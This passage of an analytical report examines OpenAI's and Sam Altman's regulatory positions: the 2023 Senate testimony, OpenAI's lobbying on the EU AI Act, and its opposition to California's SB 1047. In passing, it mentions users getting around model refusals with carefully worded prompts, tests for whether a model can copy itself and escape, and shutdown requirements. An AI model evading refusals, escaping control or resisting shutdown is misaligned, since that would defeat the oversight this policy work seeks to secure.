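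The exemption for weaker models is harder to reconcile with the hearing. Blumenthal had asked whether independent labs should test AI products and give them something like nutrition labels. Altman called it a great idea and said independent audits were "very important". He was talking about the kind of models people were already using. In the post, OpenAI described audits of models below the threshold as burdensome and said existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies. This isn't a clear contradiction, because a company can welcome audits it arranges itself and still oppose a law requiring them. But a senator who heard Altman praise audits in May could not assume he would support a bill requiring them for ChatGPT. Quartz also pointed out that it was unclear which models the exemption would cover, and therefore which ones would escape the rules Altman had proposed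 to Congress.

### What the other witnesses proposed

Marcus wanted more regulation than Altman, and sooner. He told Kennedy that he would require a safety review before widespread deployment, like the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He would also set up a nimble agency to monitor products after release, with authority to recall them, and fund research into making AI more trustworthy. To get a licence, a developer would have to make a safety case arguing that the benefits outweighed the harms, which qualified outside scientists would examine. He thought the United States probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI, and eventually an international one.

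Marcus wanted rules to apply according to how many people used a product. He told Hawley that he worried about companies deploying systems to something like 100 million people without outside review. By that standard, ChatGPT needed review immediately, however far off AGI was. Marcus had signed the pause letter, but said he mainly wanted to pause deployment, not research, until developers had good safety cases.

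Altman's test makes more sense if the main danger is a model so capable that a few users, or the model itself, could do enormous damage. Marcus's test makes more sense for false medical advice, because a mediocre model may do more harm than a brilliant one if far more people use it. A law could use both tests, and neither man argued against the other's.

Montgomery disagreed with both of them. PBS noted before the hearing that she would ask for "precision regulation" instead. This meant regulating particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, which the law would define. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI. For higher-risk uses, they would also have to assess how their systems performed on matters such as bias. She considered the EU's draft AI Act very consistent with this approach.

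She told Graham that she didn't think the country needed a new agency, and that some AI tools might need a licence. When Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency, she said "absolutely", but then talked mainly about giving regulators enough skill and resources. Her best argument was that existing regulators could already act in their own fields, and that creating an agency might delay them.

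Hirono found the weak point in IBM's plan. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a developer can't put a general-purpose model into one category of use. Rules about uses can be used to punish the fraudster, and may be enough for software that only screens loan applications, but they give the developer of a general-purpose model much less guidance about what to do before release.

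### How the senators responded

Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Graham supported a new agency, as did Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont who was preparing to reintroduce a bill to create a commission for digital technology.

Most of the doubts were about whether an agency could do the job. Blumenthal, who had spent much of his career in law enforcement, warned that without money and scientific expertise, regulators would fall far behind the companies, whose scientists would "run circles around 'em". This is a serious problem for Altman's plan in particular, because his agency would have to judge tests that the leading labs were still inventing and hire from the small group of people who understood them.

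Hawley expected the industry to capture any agency, which he thought had usually happened before. He suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue, and said clearer laws on this would be good. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits available but thought they would be too slow, since a case can last a decade. Hawley replied that the threat alone was powerful, and asked how IBM would like a $100 billion lawsuit.

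Durbin followed up on liability in writing. Altman proposed dividing responsibility among AI developers, the companies that build products on their models, and users, according to the choices each controls. A court would consider whether the developer had built reasonable safeguards and whether the user had worked around them. He thought overly strict rules would lead companies to censor their products heavily, while lax ones would let them profit at society's expense. He didn't say how much a developer should owe if it had taken reasonable care and its model still caused a disaster.

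Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and then oppose every rule proposed. He thought these witnesses were sincere. The hearing couldn't test that, because no bill before Altman defined the licence he was discussing.

### What had changed since 2015

Altman had already proposed a new agency in his 2015 essay, because the government had lost the tech community's trust. In 2023, he told Graham that the country needed one because of AI's downsides. He also proposed outside checks both times. Under the 2015 proposal, outsiders would have reviewed parts of the code during development, while the 2023 auditors would mainly judge the finished model's test results.

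The licence was a new proposal, and would have let the agency refuse permission, a power that the regulators Altman proposed in 2015 lacked. He also proposed publishing test results, whereas the demonstrations he proposed in 2015 were only for regulators. Altman was still concerned about protecting secrets in 2023, and wrote that any disclosure scheme had to keep the information secure.

Altman did not repeat several of his strictest proposals from 2015, including airgapped computers and human approval for each step of a system's self-improvement. His proposed test for whether a model can copy itself and escape addresses part of the same danger as airgapping, but a developer would run it on a model that already exists, perhaps on machines with an internet connection. Marcus, rather than Altman, raised self-improving machines at the hearing, describing them as one of the "genies" still in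 the bottle that people might never want to let out.

Altman also left out the operating rules for the first SMI, including the rule that it should have almost no effect on the world. He now argued that releasing imperfect systems early helped people learn how to make them safe, and that building a very powerful one in secret and releasing it all at once "would not go well". That argument concerned much weaker systems, so it doesn't contradict the 2015 essay. But *Governance of superintelligence* was about the kind of machine he had feared in 2015. In it, he and his co-founders predicted that superintelligence would bring astonishing economic growth, and they proposed inspections and limits on deployment. They didn't explicitly reject the old rules, but a machine that had almost no effect on the world could not have produced that growth.

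Altman had also changed how he talked about foreign competition. In 2015 he dismissed the fear that regulation would cause America to lose its lead. When Welch asked in 2023 what could go wrong with an agency, the first risk Altman named was slowing American industry so much that China or someone else moved ahead. The second was burdening start-ups and open-source projects with rules that only a company like OpenAI could comply with. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

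## What did OpenAI ask the European Union to change in the AI Act?

In September 2022, eight months before Altman called for AI licences at a Senate hearing, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper about the AI Act, a bill to regulate AI across the European Union. The paper predated ChatGPT and dealt with GPT-3, an earlier language model, the image generator DALL·E and the coding system Codex. Perrigo (2023) made it public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, five weeks after the Senate hearing.

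### How the Act sorts AI

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by their use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and put its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing between job applicants or marking exams. The main requirement for chatbots and deepfake tools was to disclose that AI was involved, and all other systems had almost no new duties.

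The *AI act* text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 requires a company selling a high-risk system to write technical documentation, keep the system's logs for at least six months, declare how accurate the system is, and design it so that a person can oversee and stop it. Before selling the system, the company must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. If the system later falls short, the company must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. These rules are weaker than the licence Altman described to the Senate, because for most high-risk uses the company does the assessment itself.

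General-purpose systems fitted this scheme badly. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can measure how often the software rejects good candidates. OpenAI could not declare one accuracy figure for GPT-3, because customers might use it for tasks as different as translating letters and summarizing legal documents. Every general-purpose system would be high-risk if regulators judged it by its most dangerous possible use, even for customers who used it only for harmless tasks, but hardly any would be if they judged it by its maker's intended purpose, since the maker had no single purpose in mind.

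While France chaired the Council of the EU, where the member governments negotiate, it proposed bringing general-purpose AI into the Act. The proposal came out on 13 May 2022, according to BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a joint statement by industry associations.

### The first meeting and the White Paper

The next month, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo obtained through a freedom of information request, they worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk and that more systems would fall into the category by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials left thinking OpenAI, like other big technology companies, feared "overregulation". The source also complained that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation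 should look like". These remarks rest on one unnamed official's memory, but the concern about high-risk status is in the Commission's record.

OpenAI's requests are set out in its *White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The published copy has a Commission filing stamp of 11 May 2023, five days before the Senate hearing, but Perrigo dates the paper to September 2022, and the products it discusses are consistent with that date.

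OpenAI made four main requests. Perrigo compared them with what he called the final text of the law, but the European Parliament's vote in June 2023 only settled its negotiating position. Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, records that members approved the amendments by 499 votes to 28 and that the matter then went back to committee for talks with the governments and the Commission. The version that Parliament adopted in March 2024 replaced those amendments.

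| OpenAI's request | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems should not be high-risk by default | They are not, but powerful "foundation models" get duties of their own | They are not, but general-purpose models get duties of their own |
| Drop the amendment that makes systems high-risk if their content seems human | Dropped, with disclosure duties instead | Dropped, with disclosure duties instead |
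| Allow safety updates without a new conformity assessment | No exemption for safety, though changes planned from the start don't count | The same |
| Limit the education and employment categories to decisions about people | Partly narrower, but with new education uses added | Broad categories, with an exemption for tools that don't materially influence decisions |

### General-purpose systems

The French draft exempted companies whose instructions ruled out every high-risk use, unless they had "sufficient reasons" to think that people might misuse the system.

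OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not checking how customers used their models. If two companies banned customers from using their models for hiring, one that investigated and found violations would lose the exemption, while one that never checked would keep it. OpenAI proposed deleting the clause and giving the exemption to any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse its system, and took reasonable measures against the risks it found.

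This is the paper's best argument, but "reasonable" is a weak standard because OpenAI did not propose that anyone outside a company check its assessments or measures. A company could discover serious misuse, respond modestly and keep its exemption.

OpenAI got the main thing it wanted, since neither later text made general-purpose systems high-risk by default. But there isn't much evidence that its paper was the reason. Microsoft, Google and the industry associations had lobbied for the same result. The US government also sent the EU an informal diplomatic paper, *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), about a month after OpenAI sent its own. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the US warning that imposing the risk-management duties on every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome, technically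 difficult and in some cases impossible". In December 2022 the member governments also kept the clause about "sufficient reasons" in their own position, three months after OpenAI had asked them to remove it.

The US government argued, correctly, that a supplier may not see what its customers do with a general-purpose system. But a small firm that builds recruitment software on GPT-3 can't examine the training data or retrain the model, even though it knows how employers will use the software. If all the duties fall on that firm, it has to vouch for things only OpenAI knows. Perrigo noted that the companies arguing for this division of duties were often larger than the ones that would have had to carry them out.

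ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and its popularity surprised the EU's legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). Parliament then created a new category, the foundation model, which is a model trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called the duties on these models perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. In *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, the law firm Fieldfisher called them "extremely far-reaching" and pointed out that companies would have to comply before putting a model on the market.

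An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the new category. OpenAI had therefore avoided the high-risk label but accepted duties it had not asked for in its White Paper.

### Content that seems human

In April 2022, two committees of the European Parliament proposed adding some content generators to the AI Act's high-risk list. The amendment covered systems that generate text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or realistic fake audio and video of real people. OpenAI said this could make both GPT-3 and DALL·E high-risk merely because they were capable of producing such content.

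OpenAI asked the EU to rely instead on the Act's disclosure rules, which already required people to reveal that content was artificial. It suggested that providers could add watermarks or keep a way to confirm whether their system had made something. It also described its own precautions, including a ban on using DALL·E to generate images of specific individuals, though it was exploring ways to relax the ban.

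The amendment was far too broad if it covered every convincing paragraph a language model could write. But disclosure is a weak replacement in the cases that worried the committees, because someone running a disinformation campaign won't disclose that they used AI. A watermark helps only if it survives copying and editing, which is especially hard for text. Nearly four years later, OpenAI was still working to extend such measures to text "as standards and tooling continue to mature" (*Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, 2026).

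Of OpenAI's requests, this one matches the outcome most closely, since the amendment it wanted removed was removed. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, told Perrigo. It is plausible that OpenAI influenced the removal, but no legislator cites its objection in the documents, and a clause that could cover nearly all generated text would have had other opponents.

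### Safety updates

The draft required a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", meaning a change that affected whether a system met the requirements or that altered its intended purpose. OpenAI feared that this would delay safety fixes. It gave the example of hate speech, which changes as new social movements arise, so a company may have to update its systems quickly.

OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety if nobody could reasonably expect them to harm health, safety or fundamental rights. If the company later had reason to believe that a change was harmful, it would have to undo it and get a new assessment before trying again. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the rule might not apply to its own general-purpose systems, but said the rule could affect products that OpenAI or its customers built on them.

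A company that finds a dangerous fault should be able to fix it before completing paperwork, but changes made for safety can also cause harm. For example, a stricter hate speech filter might delete posts in which people describe abuse they have suffered. Under OpenAI's proposal, the company would decide whether such harm was likely, and the people affected would find out after the change was made.

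OpenAI did not get this exemption. Parliament's text and the final Act instead exempt changes that a company planned for in its initial assessment. This helps with routine updates but not with fixing an unexpected fault. The exemption for planned changes is also poor evidence of OpenAI's influence, because the Commission's 2021 draft already allowed pre-planned changes to systems that keep learning after release.

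### Schools and jobs

The high-risk list covered systems for recruitment, including "advertising vacancies", and systems for assessing students. OpenAI agreed that systems deciding who gets a job should be high-risk, and said it wouldn't allow customers to use GPT-3 for that. But one of its customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, and others might use it to draft exam questions. A person would check the result in both cases. OpenAI proposed wording to cover systems that make decisions about applicants or evaluate students' performance.

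The distinction is sensible, although a person's approval doesn't guarantee much. If a model drafts a job description that needlessly demands ten years' experience and a busy manager accepts it, the requirement excludes people even though a human made the final decision.

Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that an exemption added after OpenAI's paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", because it covered systems that merely help people decide. The final Act has a similar exemption for narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work and improvements to completed human work. It does not use OpenAI's wording, and its employment category still covers targeted job advertisements. But Parliament also expanded the high-risk list in June 2023 to include systems that watch for cheating in exams. The result mostly gives OpenAI what it wanted, and the timing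 is consistent with lawmakers having borrowed from its paper, but the different wording makes that hard to prove.

OpenAI also asked for a fast way to add new high-risk uses and remove ones that proved safe. It welcomed a July 2022 proposal to let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list. The proposal came before the White Paper, so the paper could not have influenced it.

### ChatGPT and the threat to leave

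OpenAI met Commission officials again on 31 March 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. It demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features, and an employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", which meant releasing a model and adjusting it as the public uses it. According to the Commission's record, OpenAI also told the officials that instructions could make the model refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. The record does not show that OpenAI told them how often this safeguard failed. Perrigo pointed out that users could get around such refusals with carefully worded prompts.

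Two weeks later, a *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023) from Parliament's negotiations defined "foundational model" and "large training runs". Large training runs were those that needed computing resources above "a very high threshold", but the definition gave no number. The EU's legislators were thus already considering a computing threshold a month before Altman suggested one to Senator Ossoff.

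On 24 May, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters at University College London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. TIME reported that he objected mainly to the high-risk category, which might still have covered ChatGPT and GPT-4. He said the law was "not inherently flawed", but that the details mattered and "there are technical limits to what's possible". He wanted regulation somewhere between the traditional European and American approaches. DW reported that he also told Reuters that week that the draft was overregulation, and said of the people drafting it, "They are still talking about it."

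Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for industry, replied the next day that there was no point in "attempting blackmail", the Malay Mail (2023) reported. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, also used the word "blackmail", according to The Decoder's *AI overregulation* (2023). On 26 May Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave. Reuters' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* (2023) described this as reversing a threat.

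Taken literally, his remark was a truism, because a company that can't comply with a law has to stop doing whatever the law covers. But he was talking about a market of roughly 450 million people while legislators were still settling the text, and he must have known how it would sound. The Decoder thought he could be either stating the obvious or giving a warning.

Altman's objection to strict duties on GPT-4 did not reverse his Senate testimony, in which he had asked for licensing of future models and had mostly wanted GPT-4 left out. It does show how much his support for regulation depended on which models the rules covered.

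### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Chander thought OpenAI had used the public benefits of AI to "mask their financial interest" in weaker rules. Leufer read the White Paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI boasted of its safety work but refused when anyone proposed making that work the legal minimum.

He was right about the disclosure request, where OpenAI listed its own precautions as a reason not to classify its systems as high-risk. He was less fair about the first request, in which OpenAI offered to make assessing misuse and taking measures against it a legal condition of the exemption. That condition would have set a minimum standard, though a low one with no outside check.

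OpenAI's spokesperson replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that it had based its comments on its experience with GPT-3, and that the bill had changed a great deal since. The spokesperson added that the company still supported the goal of safe AI. This is a good answer to anyone who reads the White Paper as a secret rejection of the Senate testimony, but it doesn't answer Leufer, who asked why a company that considered its safeguards industry-leading would not want the law to require them.

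### The rules OpenAI now has to follow

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. It gives every company that offers a general-purpose model some basic duties. The company must document the model technically, provide information to the firms that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The first two duties appear in the list of annexes published by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. Because of the second, the small recruitment firm can now get some of the facts it needs from the model's maker.

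Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The Commission can change this threshold. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, calls computing power "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. A company may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

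Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, according to OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model, which is roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. The final Act's stricter duties therefore do not apply to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was defending in 2022, but they probably do apply to GPT-4, which it released six months later.

If Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, were above the threshold, its maker would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. It would also have to test Heron for dangerous behaviour, reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. No official would have to approve Monday's release, although Altman had wanted Congress to require such permission. The Commission could later demand documents, test Heron itself, fine the company, or order it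 to restrict or withdraw the model.

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI announced that month that it intended to sign, and said in its 2026 post that it had contributed to the Code and endorsed it. It later cited its compliance with the EU's rules when arguing about California state law.

OpenAI published its post two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The company promised to keep strengthening its compliance and described a "Frontier Governance Framework" that matches its safety practices to the Code. It wanted rules to be "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and flexible enough to adapt, and said it had supported workable rules for years. It didn't mention its 2022 objections. Because the post is a statement of intent from a company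 about to face a new enforcer, it is weaker evidence than the company's conduct in an investigation would be.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, a category OpenAI tried in 2022 to keep its products out of, still don't apply. The separate duties for general-purpose models took effect first. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to that law, lists deferred high-risk dates among its changes. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

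### Which 2015 measures were at stake?

The White Paper, which dealt with job adverts, deepfakes and hate speech filters, covered very little of what Altman proposed in 2015, when he was writing about a machine that might kill everyone. It did not discuss airgapped computers, operating rules for the first superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), public money for safety research or a new agency.

OpenAI's request about safety updates is the closest to Altman's 2015 proposals. Altman had suggested requiring a person to intervene before each new iteration of self-improving software. OpenAI asked for permission to make some changes without a fresh assessment, but its own engineers would make them, to products far weaker than SMI. The two positions would conflict only if a company used the same exemption for a system that rewrites itself, with each rewrite described as a safety improvement. OpenAI's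 proposed wording did not rule that out, probably because nobody drafting it in 2022 had such a system in mind.

The final Act is closer to the 2015 essay than the White Paper was. Altman wanted regulators to monitor companies' progress and see what their systems could do, and the EU's duties to notify, test and document achieve much of this for models above the threshold. He would have let companies keep their methods private, but the EU requires them to document how they trained their models and on what data. By endorsing the Code, OpenAI accepted more scrutiny of its methods than Altman had proposed in 2015.

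## Why did OpenAI oppose California's SB 1047?

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 mainly because it wanted the federal government, rather than a state, to regulate the most capable AI models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, nine months after Altman had asked the US Senate to require licences for powerful AI models. The bill would have required developers of models that were very expensive to train to take precautions against catastrophes. California's legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

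OpenAI had complained that European rules might cover fairly harmless products. It could not easily make the same complaint about SB 1047, because the bill applied only to the largest models.

### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached Newsom, covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that much computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if this took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, starting by 2027. The agency could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation, so a model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the bill however dangerous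 it was.

SB 1047's computing threshold was ten times the EU's and about five times what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 needed. According to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, no existing model had reached the bill's $100 million cost threshold. Altman had mostly wanted licensing to begin with models stronger than GPT-4, which was close to the level set by SB 1047.

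The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a serious crime. This last harm is similar to the accident Altman feared in 2015. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

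The main document the bill required was a safety and security protocol, written by the developer. The protocol had to describe the company's precautions, its tests for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed the protocol. A "full shutdown" meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled. The developer did not have to be able to stop copies that other people had downloaded.

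Suppose the maker of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, plans a successor that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations and $200 million of computing. The company wants to start training on 1 March 2026 and release the model on 1 October.

| Deadline | What the company would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, write the protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general |
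| Before 1 October | Test whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests so that outsiders could repeat them, add safeguards, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained |
| By 31 October | Send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights | Report it to the attorney general |
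| Every year | Hire an outside auditor, publish a redacted audit report, review the protocol and submit a new statement |

The October deadlines could have come sooner. The bill required the company to finish the tests before using the model for anything except training, evaluation or complying with the law. If its own engineers had wanted to use the model to write software in August, the company would have had to finish testing by then, and the 30 days for the compliance statement would also have started in August.

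If the company rented a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, the cluster's owner would have had to record the company's identity and how it paid, and assess whether it meant to train a covered model. The owner would also have had to be able to shut the cluster down. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that capacity would reach the bill's threshold in about twelve days.

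The bill would have barred companies from stopping or retaliating against employees who told the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that their company was breaking the rules, or that one of its models posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This protection would have applied even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Companies would also have had to give staff an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates on any investigation.

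A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state agency's thresholds, audit rules and guidance. The governor would have appointed five members, including experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and the legislature the other four. The board would have had no power to approve or reject individual models.

The attorney general could enforce the bill by suing over violations. Heron's maker could face a penalty of up to 10% of the successor's computing bill, or $20 million, for a first violation, and up to 30%, or $60 million, for a later one. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the attorney general would have to wait for a catastrophe before suing. The final text did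 not require that, and a court could have issued an injunction before anyone was hurt.

SB 1047 was therefore much weaker than a licence. Heron's maker would have decided for itself whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and the state would have had to persuade a judge that the company was wrong. Courts could have compared a developer's protocol with those of its rivals when judging whether it had taken reasonable care. If every leading lab had a poor protocol, that comparison would have made each lab look more careful than it was.

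Wiener had softened the bill before OpenAI objected publicly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported that he had removed criminal liability and a proposed Frontier Model Division. McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill* added that developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the amended version to 19 August, two days before OpenAI's letter.

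### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its letter on 21 August, signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon praised the bill's focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely. He also accepted that states could pass narrower laws on issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and could help build data centres and power plants. But he argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models.

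Kwon's first reason was national security. He objected to making California's attorney general and the new board responsible for enforcing the protocols, which would deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He thought federal bodies, such as the National Security Council, the defence and intelligence agencies and the US AI Safety Institute, had the knowledge and resources for this work.

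Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release from his office. He said that testing models for catastrophic abilities could only strengthen national security, and cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Their support shows that some people who knew the subject disagreed with Kwon, though not that a state lawyer could tell a good bioweapons test from a bad one. But the bill left the design of the tests to developers, and required the state's guidance to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute.

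Kwon also worried that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understood these risks, leaving every agency short of experts. Wiener did not address this in his press release. The problem was real, and the bill made it worse by barring board members from having a financial interest in the companies they regulated, since many experts work for those companies or own shares in them. Still, the board needed only nine people, and private auditors would have done much of the checking.

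Kwon also argued that a single set of federal policies, rather than a "patchwork" of state laws, would encourage innovation and help the United States stay ahead of China. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally deal with the issue, but said it had not done so and doubted it would. He pointed out that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had waited for Congress.

Wiener had the stronger argument. In August 2024 the choice was between one state's rules and no binding safety rules, although fifty different sets of audit rules would be a nuisance. Kwon relied partly on President Biden's executive order on AI and on voluntary commitments to the White House. Fortune (2024) noted that Biden's successor could easily undo the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. SB 1047 also would not have applied where federal law preempted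 it, so Congress could have replaced California's rules with its own.

Finally, Kwon said the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California member of Congress, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Wiener called this a "tired argument" that the industry had also used against the privacy law. He noted that SB 1047 applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered.

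That is a good answer to the threat of moving, but not to the threat of withholding models. A company that stopped serving California would escape the bill but lose its customers in the country's most populous state. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation in California. Even if the report was right, pausing the expansion would not have changed OpenAI's duties under the bill.

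Wiener said that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is not quite true, because Kwon did criticize the provisions that gave state officials authority over weapons-related protocols. He did not object to the thresholds or to any specific safety duty, including the tests, shutdown capability, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Wiener also claimed that OpenAI appeared to acknowledge the core duties as "reasonable and implementable", but Kwon left those duties out of the letter and made no such concession.

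Other opponents objected to the duties themselves. In June, Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had sent a letter signed by more than 100 start-ups. According to Silicon Republic, it argued that people who misuse language models should be responsible for the harm, rather than the developers. That objection would apply equally to a federal law with the same duties.

### The former employees, and Altman himself

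William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI after losing trust in its approach to safety, wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders the next day. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said they were disappointed but not surprised by the company's opposition. They argued that SB 1047 mostly required things OpenAI had already promised to the White House and at an international AI summit in Seoul. The main difference, they said, was that the company would have to show the public it was keeping those promises and would face consequences if it didn't.

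The two men gave reasons to doubt that promises were enough. They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, and had suffered a major security breach despite claiming strict controls. It had also told departing staff to give up the right to criticize the company or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars. They conceded that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but thought that was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

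SB 1047 would have solved only part of the problem they described. It would have protected employees who took their concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, but not those who took them to a newspaper.

Their point about earlier promises is harder for OpenAI to answer. A company might fairly object that a voluntary promise lets it judge its own compliance, while SB 1047 would leave a court to decide what counts as an "unreasonable risk". Such vagueness could worry even a careful developer. Kwon did not make this objection to the bill's content.

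The response of OpenAI's rival Anthropic also suggests that the bill's duties were manageable. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that Anthropic had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial and feasible to comply with. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* reported that Anthropic thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Aaronson, who had worked at OpenAI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Silicon Republic and McKay still listed Anthropic among the critics that week. Anthropic may have found the bill easier to accept because it had a reputation for caution to protect, but it would have had to follow the same rules as OpenAI.

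Saunders and Kokotajlo accused Altman personally of opposing regulation once it was proposed. They quoted his 2015 promise to Musk to "aggressively support all regulation" and mentioned his testimony to Congress. Altman had not signed the OpenAI letter, though. On 29 August, the day the California Senate gave the bill its final approval, he welcomed a different arrangement, under which OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST announced this in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. GZERO Media (2024) quotes Altman's post on the agreement: "we think it's important that this happens at the national level."

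TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* called this a sly dig at SB 1047. The timing makes that reading plausible, but Altman's post was about testing and did not mention the bill. The post shows that he preferred national oversight, as he had in 2023. Although he was celebrating an agreement that carried no penalties, that doesn't show he had stopped wanting national oversight to be compulsory.

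### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but rejected the company's main argument in his veto message (Newsom, 2024). He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

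Governor Newsom objected to the bill's content. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he feared it would give people a false sense of security, when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data, and that it would hold a large model to strict standards even for the most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

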